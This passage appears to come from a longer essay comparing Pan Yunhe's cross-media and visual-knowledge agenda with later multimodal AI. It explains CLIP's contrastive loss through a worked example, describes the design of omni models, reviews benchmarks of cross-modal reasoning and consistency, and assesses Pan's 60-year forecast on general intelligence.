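Much of the work on shared spaces was specified precisely enough to implement. CCA, deep CCA and the autoencoder each have an objective to optimise, and XMedia provided data and a way to score results. Visual question answering and captioning had clear inputs and outputs, though the best method was unclear.

In Pan's scheme, the step from visual knowledge to images is equally precise, because it uses existing mathematics from computer graphics. A simple camera with focal length *F* maps a point at (*X*, *Y*, *Z*), where *Z* is the distance from the camera, to (*FX*/*Z*, *FY*/*Z*) in the image. If *F* is 1,000 pixels, a 45 cm chair leg 3 metres away is 150 pixels long in the image. The reverse step is harder, because a 90 cm leg 6 metres away would also be 150 pixels long. Views from different positions can resolve this ambiguity if the software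 has or can calculate the camera positions.

In the 2020 article, Pan doesn't specify the remaining steps or give an algorithm, data format or experiment. He says that software can connect visual knowledge to a knowledge graph by "symbolic retrieval and matching", but not how it would identify which part of a model is a leg. He also doesn't explain what should happen when the network recognises a chair but the model's measurements fall outside the concept's scope. Wang and colleagues later made the prototype and scope more exact by treating them as a probability distribution over the appearance of a category's members. They acknowledge that such models are harder to train than ordinary classifiers, and say this is partly why visual knowledge is difficult to construct.

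The cat example also makes the scheme look easier than it is. Cats, tigers and leopards have similar bodies, so changing the size and proportions of a cat model can produce a fair approximation of the other two. A knowledge graph would group a beanbag chair with a kitchen chair because people sit on both, but adjusting the kitchen chair's legs and back will not produce a beanbag. For objects defined by their use, software that relies on the graph may start from a poor model.

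In *Multiple knowledge representation for big data artificial intelligence* (2021), Yang, Zhuang and Pan expanded the 2020 proposal into a framework running from raw signals to logical reasoning. They expected it to make deep learning easier to explain and better at handling new cases. *The review of visual knowledge* (2022) connected the proposal more directly to cross-media intelligence and criticized existing methods for learning features for each media type and only then combining them, which left learning and reasoning largely separate. Visual knowledge was supposed to join the two, but the benefits described in the abstract are mostly predictions.

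Visual knowledge is also narrower than cross-media intelligence. In 2016, Pan had asked for machines that could learn and infer from sound as well as language and vision. In the 2020 scheme, language has the knowledge graph and vision has its own explicit models, but sound appears only as an input to deep networks. The model of the chair, for example, could represent a cracked leg but not the creak that might indicate the crack.

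## How later multimodal AI compares with the agenda

Multimodal models, which take in and sometimes produce more than one media type, have met several of the goals Pan set in 2016. Their developers relied mainly on training with huge amounts of web data and made little use of the knowledge graphs and other explicit structures in his agenda. The best-documented work leading to these models also came from laboratories outside Pan's circle.

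### A shared space learned from the web

In January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which Alec Radford and colleagues had trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. The Wikipedia collection on which Peng and colleagues compared retrieval methods had 2,866 such pairs. CLIP uses one neural network, *f*, to turn each image into a vector scaled to length 1, and another, *g*, to do the same for each text. The similarity of image *x*ᵢ and text *y*ⱼ is the dot product *s*ᵢⱼ = *f*(*x*ᵢ)·*g*(*y*ⱼ), which is highest when the two vectors are the same.

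The training is contrastive, meaning that it raises the similarity of true pairs relative to false ones. For a batch of *N* pairs, it minimises

*L* = −(1/2*N*) Σᵢ [log(exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ)) + log(exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼᵢ/τ))]

The first fraction is the probability that CLIP assigns to the right text for image *i*, and the second is the probability it assigns to the right image for text *i*. The number τ sets how much a small difference in similarity affects these probabilities.

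Suppose a batch has only two pairs, with these similarities, and τ is 0.1:

| | "a tiger" | "a violin" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a tiger | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Photograph of a violin | 0.4 | 0.5 |

For the tiger photograph, the right caption scores 0.4 higher than the wrong one. Dividing by τ gives 4, so the right caption's probability is 1/(1 + *e*⁻⁴), or 0.98. For the violin photograph, the difference is only 0.1 and the probability is 0.73. When captions are matched to photographs instead, the probabilities are 0.88 for the tiger caption and 0.95 for the violin caption. The loss is the average of the four negative logarithms, 0.127. Most of it comes from the violin photograph, so training mainly moves that photograph away from the word "tiger". If the networks gave every item the same position, all four probabilities would be one half and the loss would rise to 0.693. CLIP therefore doesn't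 need the rebuilding step that kept the correspondence autoencoder from collapsing.

A user can sort photographs with CLIP by typing category names, and CLIP assigns each photograph to the nearest one. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, it matched a well-known classifier without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that classifier depended on. CLIP also solved the Zhejiang group's problem with new items, because *f* gives any photograph a position without a user's help. Both methods still rely on web authors' choices about which pictures and words to put together.

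*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) notes that images and texts may remain in separate regions of the shared space. The loss permits this because it only requires an image to be nearer to the right caption than to the wrong one. Subtracting 0.3 from all four similarities in the example leaves every lead, and therefore the loss, unchanged. This is enough for search, but not for a space in which distance reflects meaning across all media types.

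CLIP also left out sound, which Pan's group had started with in 2005. Meta's ImageBind added it in 2023 and was trained to match sounds and several other kinds of data with images. Text and sound could then be compared through images, much as the multimedia document had linked a roar to a photograph.

### One sequence for words, pictures and sound

A model like CLIP can rank captions, but it cannot answer questions about what it finds. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni (2025) can answer such questions because it passes text, images and audio through a single language model. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (Cho and Park, 2026) describes the design Qwen2.5-Omni shares with two other recent systems. Separate encoders turn images and audio into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words. The vectors for all the inputs then form one sequence.

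Each layer of the language model updates every vector with information from others in the sequence. In simplified form, the update adds the weighted sum Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*Vh*ⱼ to each vector *h*ᵢ, where *V* is a learned matrix and the model calculates each weight *a*ᵢⱼ from *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ. The vector for a word in a question can therefore take in information from one corner of a photograph and half a second of sound. The model writes its answer one piece at a time, using the probability *p*(*w*ₜ | *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ, *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁) to choose each piece *w*ₜ.

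The photograph of the empty kennel, the recording of distant barking and the question "Where is the dog?" could all go into such a sequence. The model's layers could then connect the broken chain with the barking, which a search along the Zhejiang graphs could not do. This is close to the learning and inference across media types that Pan had asked for. The separation he wanted to end remains only at the input, where each media type still has its own encoder.

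AI has also become better at generating media. In 2017 Peng and colleagues found few attempts to make images from text. In 2021 OpenAI's DALL·E could make them from almost any short description, and Qwen2.5-Omni can now reply in speech as well as text. But choosing and producing the right kind of output is still hard. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) tested five leading models on requests with up to three media types each in the input and output. The main score ranged from 15.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 34.9 for GPT-5.4, and the models often failed to return the requested media.

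### Method and influence

In his history of AI, Pan concluded from Cyc that machines should gain knowledge from their environment automatically. This was a good argument for the method that succeeded, and CLIP follows it closely. Under the 2017 agenda, software would also extract much of its knowledge automatically, but would store it in graphs of named entities and relations. CLIP and Qwen2.5-Omni store what they learn in millions or billions of numerical weights, which have no entry for a concept such as "chair" that a person could look up.

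This difference is relevant to whether Pan's agenda influenced later multimodal AI. OpenAI's researchers described CLIP as a simplified version of ConVIRT, a method developed by a Stanford team in 2020 for medical images and doctors' reports about them. Cho and Park credit shared spaces to CLIP, ImageBind and a related system, and cite neither Pan nor the 2017 survey. Their citations are weaker evidence than OpenAI's description, because they were testing models and did not need to trace the models' full history.

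Chinese policy is a more plausible channel of influence. The national plan made cross-media work a state priority, and Wang, Yang and Pan acknowledge funding from a National Science and Technology Major Project for their article on visual knowledge. This connects state funding to Pan's later research, but not to Qwen2.5-Omni or any other commercial model. Resemblance between such models and Pan's agenda does not show influence, because later teams could have found the idea in several other places. Researchers in Southampton, for example, had put images and text in a common space by 2004, using a statistical method from 1936.

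### Accepting several media and reasoning across them

A model that accepts pictures and sound may still reason well only about text. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by posing each of 10,220 multiple-choice questions in six versions that use different media. A barking dog, for example, might appear as a recording in the question and as one of four photographs in the answers. With four choices, guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time.

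| Question → answers | Qwen2.5-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision → text | 76.3% | 88.6% | 95.6% |
| Text → vision | 59.6% | 79.8% | 91.8% |
| Audio → text | 62.0% | 71.0% | 92.4% |
| Text → audio | 55.4% | 64.4% | 91.1% |
| Vision → audio | 50.5% | 60.8% | 86.4% |
| Audio → vision | 48.0% | 58.9% | 91.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's strongest model at the time, scored almost 30 points lower on the hardest version, from sound to pictures, than on the easiest. People scored about four points lower.

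These scores mix two abilities, since a model may fail either to recognise a sound or to reason well about it. Hua and colleagues had the same difficulty with pictures. They took 1,516 questions from a standard text exam and replaced words such as "aces" and "gas tank" with images, four or five per question on average. All 42 models did worse, by an average of 19.6 points. Gemini 3 Flash lost 4.2 points and the weakest model lost 47.4.

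Adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by no more than one point, so the longer input did not cause the loss. Accuracy fell much less when the images showed the missing words in print, so most of the loss came from difficulty recognising the objects. Some of it may also come from the test itself, since two human checkers misidentified 8 and 11 per cent of the pictures they saw.

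van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, separated reading from reasoning more cleanly. They gave 15 models the same problems as text, as an image of that text and as a mixture of the two, and counted only those that the model had transcribed without error. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer in all three forms 90.7 per cent of the time, and the weakest model 6.6 per cent. The low figure says little about media, because a model that is mostly guessing will seldom repeat itself.

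On one set of arithmetic problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 79.4 per cent with text, 50.5 with images and 60.1 with a mixture of the two, although it read the words in every image correctly. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) tested seven other models and found that they tended to skip step-by-step working when a question was presented as an image, which may explain the lower scores. GPT-5-mini scored between 93.7 and 95.1 per cent in all three forms, so the weakness is not inherent in multimodal models.

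*Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026) found no gap between speech and text in small open models once the speech was intelligible. However, the models only had to recall a single fact, and a task that simple may not reveal a gap.

Using a single language model for different media doesn't guarantee the same answer in each. Cho and Park put questions from *XModBench* to three models, once with a recording and once with an image. The two answers differed on 23 per cent of items in the best case and 70 per cent in the worst. Two random guesses among four options would differ 75 per cent of the time, so the worst case was barely more consistent than chance.

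For each test, Cho and Park then took 60 questions that a model had answered the same way in both versions, and altered the part of its internal state that carries the answer. When they made a large enough change in only one version, the model's two answers differed on 77 to 100 per cent of the questions. When they made the same change in both, the answers differed on only 5 to 25 per cent. The model evidently forms an answer separately for each input, and nothing in its design forces the two to match.

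Beyond consistency, Pan hoped that machines would combine media types, as a person does on seeing the broken chain and hearing the barking. Wang, Liu and colleagues came nearest to testing this for sound when they gave Gemini models the recording and the picture together. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 88.6 per cent with vision alone to 89.8 per cent with both, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 85.2 to 79.8. The drop shows that a second medium can make a model perform worse. The small gain is harder to interpret, because the recording and the picture carried the same information and the model could manage with one. A better test would split the evidence, so that the model needed both the kennel and the barking. Companies have released stronger models since these tests, and the gaps may have narrowed.

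### Pan's response to large models

Pan has not treated multimodal models as the completion of his programme. In an article on visual knowledge, published in a 2025 journal issue, Wang, Yang and Pan write that these models are opaque, need enormous amounts of data and computing power, generate false content, and generalise poorly beyond their training. They expect visual knowledge to relieve some of these problems because people can inspect it. It would record, for instance, that the seeds of an apple are at its centre, or that one event ended as another began. They also expect large models to make such knowledge easier to acquire.

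The spatial questions in *XModBench* give this proposal some support. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 50.1 per cent of them correctly and humans 89.7 per cent, and positions and directions are what an explicit model of a scene records best. But Gemini's weakness does not show that a system with such a model would do better. The proposal says only that it is "probably fair to assume" a benefit. Part of its case for vision is also poor, because it repeats without a source the popular claim that the brain processes images 60,000 times faster than text.

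In a second article, *Knowledge-Empowered, Collaborative, and Co-Evolving AI Models*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) take a broader view. The group includes all four people who began the retrieval work in 2005: Wu Fei, Yang Yi, Zhuang Yueting and Pan. They argue that knowledge stored only in a model's weights goes out of date, leads to false statements and is hard to explain, and they review several ways to add explicit knowledge. Developers can hide important names more often during training, so that the model learns to predict them. They can use software to search a database for relevant passages and add these to the question. They can also turn entries from a knowledge graph into sentences, such as "a chair has legs", and put those in the prompt.

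In the last two methods, explicit knowledge serves mainly as input to the neural network, which still does the reasoning. This gives the graph a smaller role than the 2017 agenda had planned. The article also recommends that a large model direct smaller specialised ones, which brings back some of the separate systems Pan wanted to leave behind in 2016. Near the end, the article predicts that systems combining text, images, audio and sensor data will be useful for "cross-media content generation" (跨媒体内容生成), among other things.

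Pan's reported remarks of September 2025 suggest a different approach. According to GMT8 Press' *Pan Yunhe, former Executive Vice President of the Chinese Academy of Engineering* (2025), he said specialised large models were becoming more important and that false output could cause serious problems in engineering and science. His remedy was to train such models on professional data and textbook-quality material. That would change what a network learns from, but would not give it an explicit structure.

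GMT8 Press' *Pan Yunhe* (2025) adds that Pan thought it might be more natural to train mature specialised models together into a general one than to start with a general model, because people become specialists before they become generalists. Both items are only a few sentences long and don't identify the occasion of his remarks, so they are weak evidence of his views. The comparison with people is also doubtful, because children learn general skills such as seeing, talking and counting long before they train as engineers.

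The opposing case is that networks learn this knowledge from enough data without anyone writing it down. Wu, Shen and colleagues concede much of this. They say that hand-designed reasoning programs usually held too few rules for complex scientific problems, which led some researchers to turn to large neural networks. Results on *XModBench* also support the opposing case. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.3 per cent on questions about singers, films and musical genres, close to the human score of 93.9 per cent. These questions concern the links between names, faces and sounds that a cross-media knowledge graph would hold. However, Google has not published everything that went into the model's training, so structured data may have contributed to the score.

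Increasing scale alone does little to reduce the remaining gaps. Among the open models that Hua and colleagues compared, ten times as much training computation was associated with a gap only 2.8 points smaller. Training on examples that mixed words with pictures reduced the gap, and models trained to reason at length had an average gap of 10.1 points, against 25.5 for the rest. Neither improvement required a knowledge graph or a visual concept with a prototype and scope. Better training therefore has more evidence behind it than Pan's explicit structures as a way to reduce differences between text and images. Pan's case is stronger where people need to check an answer, because they can inspect a rule or a measured model more readily than a neural network's weights.

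### The 60-year forecast

In 2016 Pan also wrote that machines might surpass people in specialised fields, but that surpassing them in general intelligence was "unlikely to occur in the next 60 years". The forecast runs to 2076, and he named no test for judging whether it was right.

Ten years later, machines have gone well beyond narrow specialities. *XModBench* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on recognising instruments, following moving vehicles by ear, translating between English and Chinese, and identifying singers. Because one general-purpose model attempted all these tasks, its abilities don't fit easily into Pan's exception for specialised fields. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a specialised system that Wu, Shen and colleagues cite, comes closer to his wish to combine learning with explicit knowledge. It writes mathematical proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step by logical rules.

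Gemini 2.5 Pro was not generally superior to humans. Averaged over the six versions of the questions, it answered 70.6 per cent correctly, while humans answered 91.5 per cent correctly. The older Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 55.0 per cent correctly, so the gap shrank from 36.5 points to 20.9 between the two models, both of which Google has since replaced. Pan's forecast has not yet failed, but "unlikely" is now hard to defend given that rate of change and the fifty years still to run.
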